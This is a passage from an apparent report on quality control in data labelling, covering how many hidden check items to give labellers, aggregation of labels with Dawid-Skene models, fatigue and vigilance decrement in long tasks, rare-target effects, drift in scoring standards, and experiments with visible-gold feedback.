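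Estimating sensitivity and specificity separately requires more checks, because each check counts towards only one of them. If only five of a labeller's 50 check items were harmful and the labeller got four of those right, their sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 96%. A confusion matrix for four categories has twelve independent numbers to estimate, which is too many for twenty or thirty checks.

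### Dividing a labeller's time

Every check a labeller answers takes the place of an ordinary item. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013) worked out how best to divide answers between checks and ordinary items in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, for jobs in which people estimate quantities, such as prices. Each of m labellers answers ℓ items, k of which are checks. The remaining answers cover n ordinary items, so each receives r = m(ℓ − k)/n estimates.

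In the simplest version of the model, a labeller's answer is the true value plus a personal bias plus random noise with variance σ². The buyer first estimates each labeller's bias as their average error on the k checks, then subtracts this estimate from their other answers and averages the corrected answers to each item.

Two sources of error remain. The noise in r answers contributes σ²/r to the expected squared error of the average. Each bias estimate has a variance of σ²/k, and averaging over r people reduces its contribution to σ²/(rk). The total is

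σ²/r × (1 + 1/k)

More checks make the bracket smaller but also reduce r. Substituting for r leaves (1 + 1/k)/(ℓ − k) to minimise. The minimum is at k = √(ℓ + 1) − 1, or roughly √ℓ, which is the square-root rule.

Someone who answers 100 items should therefore get about 9 checks, and someone who answers 2,500 should get about 49. The best share of checks falls from 9% to 2% as the job gets longer, which is a good argument against using a fixed percentage. The number of checks doesn't need to be exact, but it shouldn't be very low. For 100 items, the squared error is 3% above its minimum with 5 checks and 7% above with 20, but 65% above with only one.

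The rule becomes approximately √(2ℓ) if labellers differ in how noisy they are rather than in bias, and approximately √(3ℓ) if they differ in both. These versions hold only when the numbers of checks and answers are large.

The buyer can also use all the answers to estimate the biases and the true values together. If one person's prices are consistently higher than other people's for the same products, that is evidence of bias even without checks. With this method, the best number of checks is about ℓ/√n, assuming random assignment and as many labellers as items. For 100 answers per person, that is 5 checks with 400 ordinary items and 1 with 10,000. The buyer still needs some checks, because they can't tell from the answers alone whether the whole crowd is guessing $5 too low or the products are worth $5 less.

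The researchers asked 155 students to estimate the prices of 80 household items, and the students shared a bias of this kind, tending to guess too low. The two-stage rule gave somewhat fewer checks than the best number for these data, but following it reduced accuracy only slightly. The rule came closer to the best number for a second dataset, in which 386 people predicted the margins of American football games.

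Joint estimation is riskier when its assumptions are wrong. In simulations where labellers had biases but the model assumed none, the joint method needed almost half of all answers to be checks and was less accurate than the two-stage method.

The square-root rule depends on subtracting a person's bias from a numerical answer, a correction with no direct equivalent for labels such as "harmful" and "harmless". It also assumes that the buyer keeps everyone and corrects their answers. Nine checks may be enough to adjust a person's price estimates, but they are too few to decide fairly whether to remove someone.

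### Deciding after each answer

For work with two possible answers, Bragg and colleagues designed a controller that makes the decision to remove a labeller part of its calculation. It treats each labeller as either skilful or unskilful and updates the probability that they are skilful after each check. In their main simulation, skilful labellers were 90% accurate on average, unskilful ones were 60% accurate, and there were equal numbers of each, so a new labeller starts with a 50% probability of being skilful. A correct answer on the first check raises this to 60%, and a wrong one lowers it to 20%. Four correct answers in a row raise it to 84%, but a mistake on the fifth check lowers it to 56%.

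The controller also assumes that after any item, a labeller may stop paying attention and guess from then on. These figures ignore that possibility. Only checks can reveal such a lapse, because ordinary items have no known correct answer, so the controller's confidence in a labeller falls the longer they work without a check.

The controller uses a points system to choose between giving a labeller a check, giving them an ordinary item and replacing them. A correct label on an ordinary item earns 1 point, and a wrong one loses a/(1 − a) points, where a is the lowest accuracy the buyer will accept. If a is 75%, a wrong label loses 3 points, and a labeller who is exactly 75% accurate averages zero. The system also subtracts the cost of paying for each answer, for both checks and ordinary items.

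A check earns no points, but it can prevent a long run of bad labels, so the controller compares expected total points over the labeller's whole likely stay. Checks are most valuable early on, when the controller has little data on the labeller and much of the work is still to come. The controller has to estimate how common skilful labellers are, how accurate each type of labeller is, and how often people lapse or leave. It starts with an ordinary fixed policy and gradually switches to its own.

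In simulations, a policy that started with a burst of checks, then checked about one in every six items and added checks after a mistake, beat a fixed policy of 4 checks in every 20 items. It did so whether skilful people made up 80%, 50% or 20% of the crowd. One in six is only slightly below the fixed policy's one in five, so much of the advantage probably came from when the policy tested people and whom it dismissed. When simulated labellers never lapsed, it was best to do all the testing at the start.

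The researchers also replayed recorded answers from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had matched phrases to Wikipedia articles. The target accuracy was 85%. The fixed policy in this test gave each worker seven checks at the start and dismissed anyone who missed more than one.

| Dataset | No checks | Seven checks at the start | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinWiki | 79.8% (3,857) | 87.5% (2,895) | 90.8% (2,656) |
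| Rajpal | 84.9% (8,885) | 86.8% (7,629) | 87.7% (6,867) |
| LinTag | 76.3% (3,999) | 78.4% (2,842) | 79.6% (1,253) |

*Accuracy of the labels, with the number of labels in brackets.*

The adaptive policy earned 111% more points than the fixed one on LinWiki and 35% more on Rajpal. Accuracy was only 3.3 and 0.9 percentage points higher, with 8% and 10% fewer labels, but the scoring magnifies small differences because, at a target of 85%, one wrong label cancels nearly six right ones. The gain was largest on LinWiki because some inaccurate labellers there had answered many items. In the other two datasets, such labellers tended to leave early anyway. No policy reached the target on LinTag, where few labellers were accurate enough.

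The recordings didn't show the order in which people had answered, so the researchers shuffled the answers. As a result, the replay could not test how well the controller detects lapses. They compared the controller with continuous checking only in simulation. The points system deducts no points for dismissing a labeller, so it gives the controller no incentive to avoid a false removal if a replacement is likely to be as good. A buyer who cares about treating labellers fairly would need to add a penalty for false removals.

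Labellers may also be good at one type of item and bad at another. In *Task Recommendation in Crowdsourcing Based on Learning Preferences and Reliabilities* (2018), Kang and Tay designed methods for deciding how many checks to give each person in each category of work, but they tested them only in simulation.

### Combining checks with agreement

Check items provide only a small part of the evidence about labellers' accuracy, since agreement between labellers is evidence too. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing any true answers. They applied the method to patient records, in which different observers may record the same fact differently.

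The method begins by taking the majority's answer to each item as provisionally true. It uses those answers to estimate a confusion matrix for each labeller, then uses the matrices to work out the answers again, giving more weight to accurate people. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing. If labeller j gave the answer aⱼ, the probability that the true answer is k is proportional to

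πₖ × C₁(k, a₁) × C₂(k, a₂) × …

where πₖ is how common answer k is, and Cⱼ(k, aⱼ) is how often labeller j gives that answer when the truth is k.

Suppose that harmful and harmless items are equally common. One labeller, who is 90% accurate on both kinds, marks an item harmful, and two others, who are each 60% accurate on both kinds, mark it harmless. The odds that it is harmful are 9 × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1, so the method gives the item an 80% chance of being harmful even though most of the labellers marked it harmless. When the method next estimates the labellers' matrices, it counts the item as 0.8 of a harmful item and 0.2 of a harmless one.

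The buyer can include check items simply by fixing their answers at the known values, so they count in full while other items count as fractions. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) reviews earlier studies and reports that even a small number of known answers can improve accuracy. The benefit is greatest when each item has few labels, and known answers become essential when labellers are unreliable or share a bias. With a shared bias, the majority vote is a bad starting point, and the repeated steps can raise the estimated probability of the wrong answer.

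Researchers now apply the same method to AI raters. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined the labels of two language models that had classified how programmers used AI. Two raters can't form a majority when they disagree, so the researchers used 400 human labels to set the starting values for the models' confusion matrices. They also assumed that each model is right more often than not.

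The method assumes that each labeller behaves consistently throughout and that labellers' errors are independent given the true answer. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states both assumptions explicitly. The second fails when hard items mislead many people at once or when labellers copy from each other, and it may fail when two language models have similar training. The shared errors then make the labellers look more accurate than they are.

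One extension, the GLAD model described by Jin and colleagues, accounts for item difficulty. It gives the probability of a right answer as 1/(1 + exp(−e/exp(d))), where e is the labeller's ability and d is the item's difficulty. A labeller with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item of difficulty 0 and 68% of the time on one of difficulty 1. A labeller who happened to get hard items is therefore penalised less for their mistakes. The drawback is having to estimate the difficulty of every item as well.

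Jin and colleagues regard sparse data as the main weakness of Dawid and Skene's method. If each person answers only a few items, their answers provide too little evidence to estimate their confusion matrix. One remedy is to estimate a single accuracy figure per person. Another is to borrow information from similar labellers or the whole crowd. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Crowdsourced Relevance Coding* (Carpenter, 2011) takes the second approach, treating people's sensitivities and specificities as draws from a common distribution, and also includes known answers. A labeller with three answers gets an estimate close to the crowd's average, while one with three hundred gets an estimate that mostly reflects their own work.

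Bragg and colleagues point out that identifying a bad labeller from agreement is also slow, because it needs many answers per person and several people per item. Checks are therefore better for deciding who should continue during a job, while the combined method is better for working out the final labels afterwards.

### When accuracy changes

A score that averages all of a labeller's checks can hide a recent decline. If a labeller gets 90 of their first 100 checks right and then 12 of the next 20, their overall score is still 85%, although their recent accuracy is 60%. A score over only the last 20 checks would show the decline, but any score based on 20 checks has a wide margin of error. Models of changing accuracy are designed to use older answers without giving them full weight.

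Jung and Lease (2015) studied when to use a limited supply of checks in *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision*. Their data came from 49 people who had judged whether web pages were relevant to search queries, with an average of 134 judgements each. For each person, they trained a model to predict whether the next judgement would be right. One version used all the known answers at the start, and the other used ten at the start and spread the rest over the later work.

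With 15 known answers per person, spreading them out raised the accuracy of the predictions from 56.1% to 58.6%. With 20, accuracy rose from 59.6% to 61.3%. With 25 or more, the differences were under one percentage point. Spreading helped more for people whose pattern of right and wrong answers changed more over time. Even the better predictions were weak, since always predicting "right" for a labeller who is right 70% of the time would be correct 70% of the time.

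Jung and Lease improved their results further by also learning from the unchecked judgements. They didn't know whether each of these was right, so they entered it twice, once as right and once as wrong, and weighted the two entries by the labeller's accuracy on the known answers. They used the lower end of the margin of error for that accuracy so that a few lucky answers didn't count too much. They then divided the weights by 1, 2, 3 and so on as the last known answer became more distant. With 15 known answers, this raised the accuracy of the spread-out version from 58.6% to 61.8%. With 60, it reached 79.1%, slightly below the 79.8% of the version that used all its known answers at the start. Spreading checks out is most useful when a buyer has very few of them.

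Other models combine several people's labels while allowing each person's accuracy to change. *A Light-weight, Effective and Efficient Model for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (2022) updates its estimate of each labeller's quality after every item. *Attention-Aware Answers of the Crowd* (Tu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) models a labeller's changing attention and estimates how many items suit each person.

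Whether the extra complexity is worthwhile depends on how much accuracy really changes. *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms* (2024) found that some labellers' accuracy on a single set of tasks differed from their overall accuracy by more than 50 points. For two labellers with over 50,000 labels each, accuracy on one set moderately predicted accuracy on the next few. Chance in small sets, or hard items arriving together, could explain part of this. By contrast, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that labellers' accuracy changed very little over their time on a job.

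## Whether accuracy falls during long tasks

A labeller may judge the five-hundredth item less carefully than the fifth. If so, checks from the first hour are a poor guide to accuracy in the fourth. Studies appear to contradict each other, partly because some follow people through months of voluntary work and others through half an hour of watching a screen, and partly because several measure speed or agreement instead of accuracy.

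### Four reasons for a falling average

Suppose a group's average score on check items drops from 90% in the first hour to 85% in the fourth. The labellers may be tired, or they may have learned how little care the buyer will accept and be taking only that much, which is called satisficing. The later items may also be harder or longer. In a face-labelling experiment described in a later section, accuracy fell as labellers completed more tasks, and it was also lower for pictures with more faces.

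The fourth possibility is that the group of labellers has changed. If half the labellers are 95% accurate and half 85%, the average is 90%. If the more accurate half leaves, the average falls to 85%, even though nobody's work has got worse. If the less accurate half leaves, the average rises, which can hide a real decline in accuracy among those who stay.

| Cause | What else should happen | Data needed |
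|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Accuracy recovers after rest, then falls again | The time of every answer and break |
| Satisficing | Rest makes no difference, but stricter checking does | Scores before and after a change in checking |
| Harder items | Fresh labellers also do badly on the late items | Items in random order, or the same items early and late |
| Changing mix of people | Each person's own accuracy stays level | Labeller identities, so that each person is compared with themselves |

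Practice complicates all of these comparisons, because someone who gains three points of accuracy from practice and loses three to tiredness will seem not to have changed. In *XRIndex*, 249 people searched X-ray images for security threats, and their accuracy rose from 74% in the first block to 79% in the second.

Detecting a decline of this size also takes nearly 700 checks in each period, the same number as for comparing two people who are 90% and 85% accurate. No labeller answers that many in an hour. A hundred labellers with seven checks each in the first hour and seven in the fourth would be enough, but the result would apply to the group and not to any one person.

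### Months of work on Mechanical Turk

*A Glimpse Far into the Future*, by Hata and colleagues, is the largest study of whether accuracy falls during long tasks. It analysed about nine million annotations from three image-labelling jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and focused on workers who had completed at least 100 tasks of three or four minutes each.

| Job | Annotations | People with 100 or more tasks | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end |
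|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of images | 5.4 million | 657 of 2,674 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about images | 0.8 million | 128 of 2,179 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Verifying those questions and answers | 2.7 million | 177 of 3,913 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Individuals' accuracy rose or fell by about three points on average, so the stable averages don't hide large gains and losses that cancel out. Workers stayed a long time, with the median person in the description job completing 349 tasks, or about 23 hours of work, and the busiest 1% averaging the equivalent of 45 eight-hour days.

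Wording became slightly more repetitive. The share of two-word sequences in consecutive tasks that were distinct fell from 82.4% to 78.4% for descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% for questions. The researchers classed about 7% of the people writing descriptions and 2% of those writing questions as satisficing, because they had settled on stock phrases that suited almost any image. Those phrases were true, so they counted as correct. Verification also got about 25% faster, from 4.5 seconds an item to under 3.4, with no loss of accuracy, so speeding up does not prove carelessness.

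People's early accuracy was a good guide to their later accuracy. For those who completed at least 200 question-writing tasks, average accuracy on the first five predicted accuracy over the last tenth of their stay with an average error of 3.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when the crowd's average was used as the prediction for everyone. This doesn't mean that five check items are enough, because each task contained 14 questions and answers, so five tasks supplied 70 judged items. A more elaborate model reduced the error to 1.4 points using the first 200 tasks, but that figure makes the model look more accurate than it is. For someone who did little more than 200 tasks, the first 200 include most of the work the model was meant to predict.

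The study judged correctness by the majority vote of three labellers. This reliably tested whether a description was true. The researchers' own judgements matched the majority on 98.2% of 1,000 items, and new voters reached the same decision on 99.3% of 15,000 items six months later. The vote would not detect a shift from precise descriptions to vague but true ones, or the voters all becoming more lenient.

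Restricting the analysis to people who completed 100 tasks leaves out anyone who got tired or bored and quit after 50. This omission matters less to someone buying labels than to a psychologist, because the people who stayed produced 66% to 95% of the annotations, depending on the job.

The researchers measured time as a percentage of each person's whole stay, which is a more serious limitation for studying fatigue. Suppose a labeller's accuracy falls from 92% to 86% during every three-hour session and recovers overnight. The first and last tenths of a long stay would each contain several sessions, so accuracy would average about 89% in both. The study is good evidence that fatigue doesn't build up over weeks of work that people can leave at any time, but it can't rule out a decline within each session.

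### Working to the pass mark

Labellers might also be consistent because they have found the level of effort that the buyer accepts. To test this, the same researchers gave 1,134 people a job verifying simple statements about images. Each task had 58 items, three of which were checks, and a labeller's rating was the share of their last 30 checks that they answered correctly. The researchers randomly set the pass mark at 96% or 70%. They showed some labellers their rating and the pass mark, and told the others only whether each task had passed. A labeller whose rating was below the pass mark could still have a task passed by answering all three of its checks correctly.

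| Pass mark | Average rating, mark shown | Average rating, mark not shown |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 93.6% | 93.3% |
| 96% | 95.2% | 94.2% |

Neither the pass mark nor showing it to labellers had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Labellers who knew that 70% was enough still averaged about 94%, which counts against Liu and colleagues' prediction that labellers reduce their effort towards the minimum needed to pass. But these checks were extremely easy. One paired a description of a tall sailboat with a picture of a woman in a white dress. Dropping to 70% would have saved almost no work, so the experiment is a weak test of the prediction for tasks where a careful answer takes several minutes.

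The pass mark affected who stayed. Of the 267 people who could see a mark of 96%, 200 stopped working once their rating fell below it. That mark allows one mistake in 30, so a labeller whose true accuracy is 95% would fall below it about 45% of the time. Many of those who left were probably adequate. In the group that could see a mark of 70%, almost everyone carried on after their rating dipped.

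### Sustained attention in the laboratory

Laboratory evidence for decline is much older. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force noticed that radar operators became less efficient over a shift. *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* describes the test that the psychologist Norman Mackworth then devised, in which people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and responded whenever it made a double step. They began to miss more of these steps after about half an hour. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement.

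Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review 75 years of research into what causes it. Observers may become worse at telling targets from non-targets, or they may demand more evidence before they report one. Researchers separate the two by comparing hits (the share of targets reported) with false alarms (the share of non-targets reported):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

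Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations, and a higher d′ means better discrimination. Suppose a labeller starts by flagging 80% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of 2.1. Later the labeller flags 65% and 4%. The d′ is still 2.1, but the labeller has become more reluctant to flag anything. If the labeller had still flagged 10% of harmless answers, d′ would have fallen to 1.7.

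Accuracy can rise when a labeller becomes more reluctant to flag answers as harmful. If one answer in ten is harmful, this labeller's accuracy rises from 89% to 93% while sensitivity, the share of harmful answers flagged, falls from 80% to 65%.

Psychologists still disagree about which change is more common. By the late 1970s, studies usually found that observers became more reluctant to report targets, often with no loss of discrimination. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found worse discrimination in most of them. Klein and Feltmate explain that researchers have since challenged this result, partly because many experiments produce too few false alarms to measure d′ well. Observers may also have missed every target during periods when they looked away or daydreamed.

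According to *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, accuracy falls faster when items arrive quickly, the signal is faint and the task puts a heavy load on memory. Most labellers set their own pace, and each item stays on the screen until they answer, so laboratory results probably overstate the risk for them. But labellers who apply long guidelines from memory do have a heavy memory load.

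Evidence from real workplaces is scarce. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 indexed studies of the vigilance decrement, four of which were done in real workplaces. One of the four found a decline among radar operators after 30 to 45 minutes. Another found no decline among 16 operators watching live air traffic mixed with simulated data.

### Rare targets

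People also miss more targets when targets are rare. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* summarises a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in which detection fell from about 93% to 70% when the share of images with a target dropped from 50% to 1%. This effect can be mistaken for fatigue, because a labeller who starts a safety job expecting many harmful answers may miss a larger share of them as they gradually learn that such answers are rare.

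Experts are susceptible too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the cases they read had cancer, and they missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 planted cases in a laboratory, where half had cancer, and missed only 12% despite a session of about three hours. The higher share of cancers therefore seems to have mattered more than any tiredness. The settings differed in other ways too. For example, the radiologists knew that the laboratory readings would not affect a patient, though if anything that should have made them less careful.

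Planting more targets may help people miss fewer rare ones. Many airports project images of fictional weapons onto X-rays of real bags. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this raises the share of bags with a threat, gives screeners feedback and measures their performance. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with students searching for a letter T among Ls. Adding 50 known targets, with feedback, to 250 ordinary trials made the students better at finding the ordinary targets. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, detection on ordinary trials rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. The benefit came from making targets seem more common, and feedback alone did not explain it.

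Planted targets helped students find only targets of the same kind. When every planted target was a T, students became no better at finding the other target, an O. By analogy, checks about weapons may keep labellers alert to weapons but not to self-harm. Planting targets may also be no better than the alternatives. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

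Check items can therefore change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. Suppose 1% of ordinary items are harmful, and checks make up a tenth of the queue, with half of them harmful. Harmful items are then 5.9% of what labellers see, so labellers will probably catch more of the ordinary ones. Hata and colleagues also suggest testing proven labellers less often. In a job with rare targets, this would make harmful items rare again and leave the buyer with too few checks to notice that sensitivity had fallen.

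### Shifts in scoring standards

Labellers using a rating scale can change their standards without making obvious mistakes. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, studied several hundred thousand scores that judges had given to web pages for Microsoft's Bing search engine. The judges were trained, audited and paid by the hour, so they had little reason to rush.

Within a session, scores rose by about 1.1 points an hour on a 100-point scale. The five possible grades were 25 points apart, so this is equivalent to about one page in 23 moving up a grade after an hour. Scores also varied less from one page to the next, and each label took 0.16 seconds less than the one before. The pages came in random order and the analysis allowed for differences between judges, so harder items or a changing mix of judges are unlikely to explain these trends. Practice could explain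 the faster labelling, but Thomas and colleagues think the drift towards similar, favourable scores suggests that judges were thinking less. They had no correct answers for these pages, so they could not measure how much accuracy fell.

The time of day mattered more. Judges gave scores almost two points above average at 2 p.m. and much lower ones between 2 and 6 a.m. The day of the week could also shift scores by up to two points. Versions of the search engine usually differ by a few points at most, so a comparison could give the wrong result if judges scored one version at night and the other in the early afternoon.

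In April 2021, a Bing metric that normally varied by about 0.1 points a day fell by nearly 1.5 points almost overnight. The team found no change in the judging system, the workload or the search engine that would explain it. The drop came mainly from judges in a few countries and coincided with the start of a major religious festival widely observed there. Fasting, late nights or a changed routine could have affected the judges, but nobody interviewed them, so the cause is uncertain. When the team collected new labels, the scores returned to normal. If all the judges in a country shift together, they will still agree with one another, so a buyer needs check items with scores settled in advance to detect the change.

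Examination boards use hidden check items to monitor their markers. Senior examiners mark some scripts in advance, and the marking software mixes these into each marker's queue. If a marker always gives two marks too few, the board can add two marks to every script they mark. If the gap grows steadily from zero on Monday to two marks on Friday, adding the average of one mark would leave Monday's candidates with one mark too many and Friday's with one too few. The board would need enough pre-marked scripts on each day to estimate this drift.

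### Recent studies of data labelling

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports the steepest decline in a recent labelling project. Three students labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, in seven batches. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Neither tweet length nor uncertainty about the tweets' language explained the fall. The students worked faster over time, but most of the speed-up came before agreement dropped.

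The researchers suspect that the students became less engaged, because their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9. This is weak evidence, since shuffling labels in the proportions of the finished dataset would produce runs of about 1.6. A slightly different mix of tweets in the later batches could explain much of the change.

Timing was a better predictor of agreement, which was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of each other and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Later batches overlapped with tests and deadlines, and the students spread their work over more days. The researchers think that people who label a tweet at the same time are in a similar frame of mind. The students may instead have sometimes worked side by side and talked. The tool hid their labels from each other, but three people who label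 each of about 900 tweets within a minute of one another have probably coordinated, and 0.98 is very high for a task with an ambiguous boundary between "negative" and "neutral". If so, part of the apparent decline came from the students returning to independent judgement.

In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) used a design that better separates changes in people from changes in items. Each of 25 annotators labelled 30 dialogues for signs of social influence, spent two weeks on about 174 others, and then labelled the original 30 again. The average time per dialogue fell from 6.6 to 5.9 minutes. Psychologists and communication experts listed 3.3 consequences of the influence per dialogue, up from 2.3, while non-experts hardly changed. Several weeks of demanding work therefore didn't make the answers less detailed, though longer lists are not necessarily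 more accurate, and the annotators had seen the dialogues before.

There is no direct evidence on whether preference labellers become less accurate during long tasks. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that stress or strain could change which answers people prefer. Public datasets usually omit how long a labeller had been working, when they took breaks and what they had seen earlier. Most public evidence of strain comes from safety labelling and content moderation, and the same workers may move between those jobs and preference comparisons.

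In their model, the recorded preference is an average over labellers' states. Suppose 70% of labellers prefer a careful answer when fresh but only 55% do when tired, and half the labels come from tired people. About 62.5% of the labels will then favour the careful answer, and collecting more labels under the same conditions won't correct the figure.

### Breaks, shorter sessions and variety

In laboratory experiments, breaks reduce the decline in performance. Klein and Feltmate report that Mackworth could reduce or eliminate it with a half-hour rest, a telephone call or feedback on performance, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In another experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both the fall in detection and the slowing of responses.

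Letting labellers decide when to rest may not be enough. Hata and colleagues cite earlier research in which people misjudged how long a break they needed and returned to work before they had recovered. *BanglaMemeX* (2026) imposed breaks on its annotators, who labelled 3,000 memes for qualities such as sarcasm and offensiveness. They worked in blocks of 45 to 50 minutes, with compulsory breaks of 10 to 15 minutes and a soft limit of 40 to 50 memes a day. The limit was based on a trial period in which annotators said they became less attentive beyond it. The project had no comparison group on a different schedule, so it can't show how much the schedule helped.

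The right session length depends on the work. In *Chain-of-Talkers (CoTalk)* (2025), new annotators wrote or spoke detailed image descriptions in ten-minute rounds, and their output fell from 0.40 to 0.25 pieces of information per second in the fourth round.

 That is a loss of speed and not necessarily of accuracy, but it began after only half an hour.

Evidence for varying the work is weaker. Klein and Feltmate report that some early theorists of vigilance thought variety kept people alert. But Thomas and colleagues list task switching among the human factors that affected labels at Bing, so mixing jobs may also introduce errors. A buyer could test this for a particular job by randomly assigning labellers to mixed or uniform queues and comparing their check scores hour by hour.

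### When to expect a decline

The stable accuracy on Mechanical Turk is compatible with the decline in the laboratory, because the Turk labellers set their own pace, worked on clear items and could stop when they liked. Accuracy is most likely to fall within a session when an employer fixes the hours, items arrive quickly, and the labeller is looking for something rare or faint and gets little feedback. Contract safety labelling can meet most of these conditions. For short, voluntary jobs with clear answers, choosing good labellers will probably improve quality more than managing their hours.

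Long comparisons of chatbot answers fall in between. The Bing results suggest tired labellers will drift towards quick, similar judgements, which easy check items may not detect. A buyer worried about this should spread difficult checks evenly over each session, record when labellers take breaks, and compare each person's late answers with their early ones.

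## Giving labellers feedback on their accuracy

Labellers often work for hours without learning whether their answers are right. Feedback can correct those who have misunderstood the task and remind careless ones that the buyer is checking. It does little for labellers who already understand the task and work carefully, so its effect should depend heavily on why people are making mistakes.

### Timing, detail and source

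*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* describes feedback by when it comes, how detailed it is and who gives it. A program can respond within seconds if it already has the right answer. An expert or another labeller takes longer, but can judge work that has no answer key.

Fast feedback matters because labellers repeat a misunderstanding until somebody corrects it. If a labeller misreads a rule that applies to one item in ten, and an expert reviews the work after 300 items, about 30 labels are wrong by then. Automatic feedback on check items would usually catch the mistake sooner. If one item in ten is a check, only one in a hundred is a check that involves the rule, so the labeller would make about ten mistakes on average before seeing a correction.

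Buyers also have to decide whether to show labellers the right answer or only a score. CVAT's *Immediate job feedback* describes how the image-labelling tool shows labellers their score and the lowest acceptable score when they finish a job, but not which images they got wrong. If the score is too low, they can correct the work and submit it again. The buyer limits the number of attempts, and CVAT suggests starting with three. With unlimited attempts, a labeller could change one label at a time and watch the score until they had worked out which images were checks and what the answers were.

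CVAT also offers up to three hints when it rejects a job, for example that the labeller has confused two classes or missed objects of a certain kind. A hint appears only if the checks contain at least three errors of that type, and it doesn't identify the images or the correct class. This is a good compromise, because a labeller who learns that they confuse vans with trucks can reread that part of the guidelines while the checks stay secret.

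An even simpler form of feedback is the number of checks a labeller has failed. In *Intentonomy*, Jia, Wu and colleagues (2020) periodically messaged their photo labellers with this number. Labellers said they liked this, and one found it reassuring, but the researchers didn't measure whether the messages made anyone more accurate.

### What feedback gives away

Visible gold gives labellers much more information, but each correction reveals that an item was a check. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* notes that third-party browser plug-ins may let people detect checks that others have flagged. If a labeller is 70% accurate but recognises four checks in ten and knows their answers, their score on the checks rises to 82% even though their ordinary work has not improved. The buyer therefore has to keep replacing exposed items.

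The projected weapons in airport screening reduce this problem. Once the screener has responded, the software tells them whether they caught the weapon. It also has to tell them that the weapon was fictional, or they would open the bag to look for it. But the same weapon can appear in many other bags, so a screener can't pass the next test just by remembering earlier answers. They could still come to recognise the stored pictures of weapons, so the collection needs renewing too. A buyer of text labels can do something similar by planting one kind of error in many different answers.

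Airport screeners get this feedback only on planted threats, and usually nobody tells them when they miss a real weapon. Better detection in airports wouldn't prove that feedback works, because planting threats also makes threats more common, and that higher frequency is what helped in Becker and colleagues' letter-search experiment.

### An experiment with faces

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* reports the most detailed test of visible gold. Labellers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were asked to draw a box around every face in an image. The set had 140 images, ten for each number of faces from 1 to 14. Labellers couldn't know how much work an image involved until they had searched it, and they could finish sooner by leaving some faces out. All the labellers had already qualified for box-drawing work, and each version of the task used different labellers.

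The researchers scored each box by its overlap with the true one:

overlap score = area that both boxes cover / area that either box covers

If a labeller draws a box of the right size but puts it 10 pixels too far to one side, it scores 82% on a face 100 pixels wide and 67% on a face 50 pixels wide, so small faces are harder to score well on. An image's score is the average over all its true faces, and a missed face counts as zero. A labeller who finds eight of ten faces and scores 85% on each of those eight gets 68% for the image. A box drawn where there is no face doesn't lower the score.

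In the baseline version, 24 labellers worked without checks. They earned 16 cents for an image with one to seven faces and 44 cents for one with eight to fourteen. This averages four cents a face, but the rate fell from 16 cents for an image with one face to 2.3 cents a face for an image with seven. As the number of faces rose, labellers found a smaller share of them and their average score fell. Their effort declined within single images, though carelessness may not fully explain the drop. Labellers also scored worse on small faces in every version of the task.

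The researchers then tried several remedies. Two matched pay to effort. One paid four cents per face, set in advance. The other guaranteed four cents per image and added a bonus afterwards for each further face labelled correctly. Task splitting divided an image into jobs of up to three faces, each marked with a dot taken from either the answer key or other labellers. In the iterative version, each person added up to three boxes, corrected earlier ones or declared the image finished. The last remedy was regular visible gold, in which one task in five was a check and labellers couldn't predict which.

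| Version | Average score | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Regular visible gold | 75.5 | 168 seconds |
| Baseline | 73.7 | 183 seconds |
| Task splitting, labellers' dots | 71.7 | 614 seconds |
| Pay per face | 69.1 | 227 seconds |
| Task splitting, dots from the key | 67.5 | 558 seconds |
| Bonus per face | 59.5 | 243 seconds |
| Iterative | 55.6 | 164 seconds |

Only visible gold beat the baseline. Task splitting with labellers' dots was not significantly different from it, and the other four were significantly worse.

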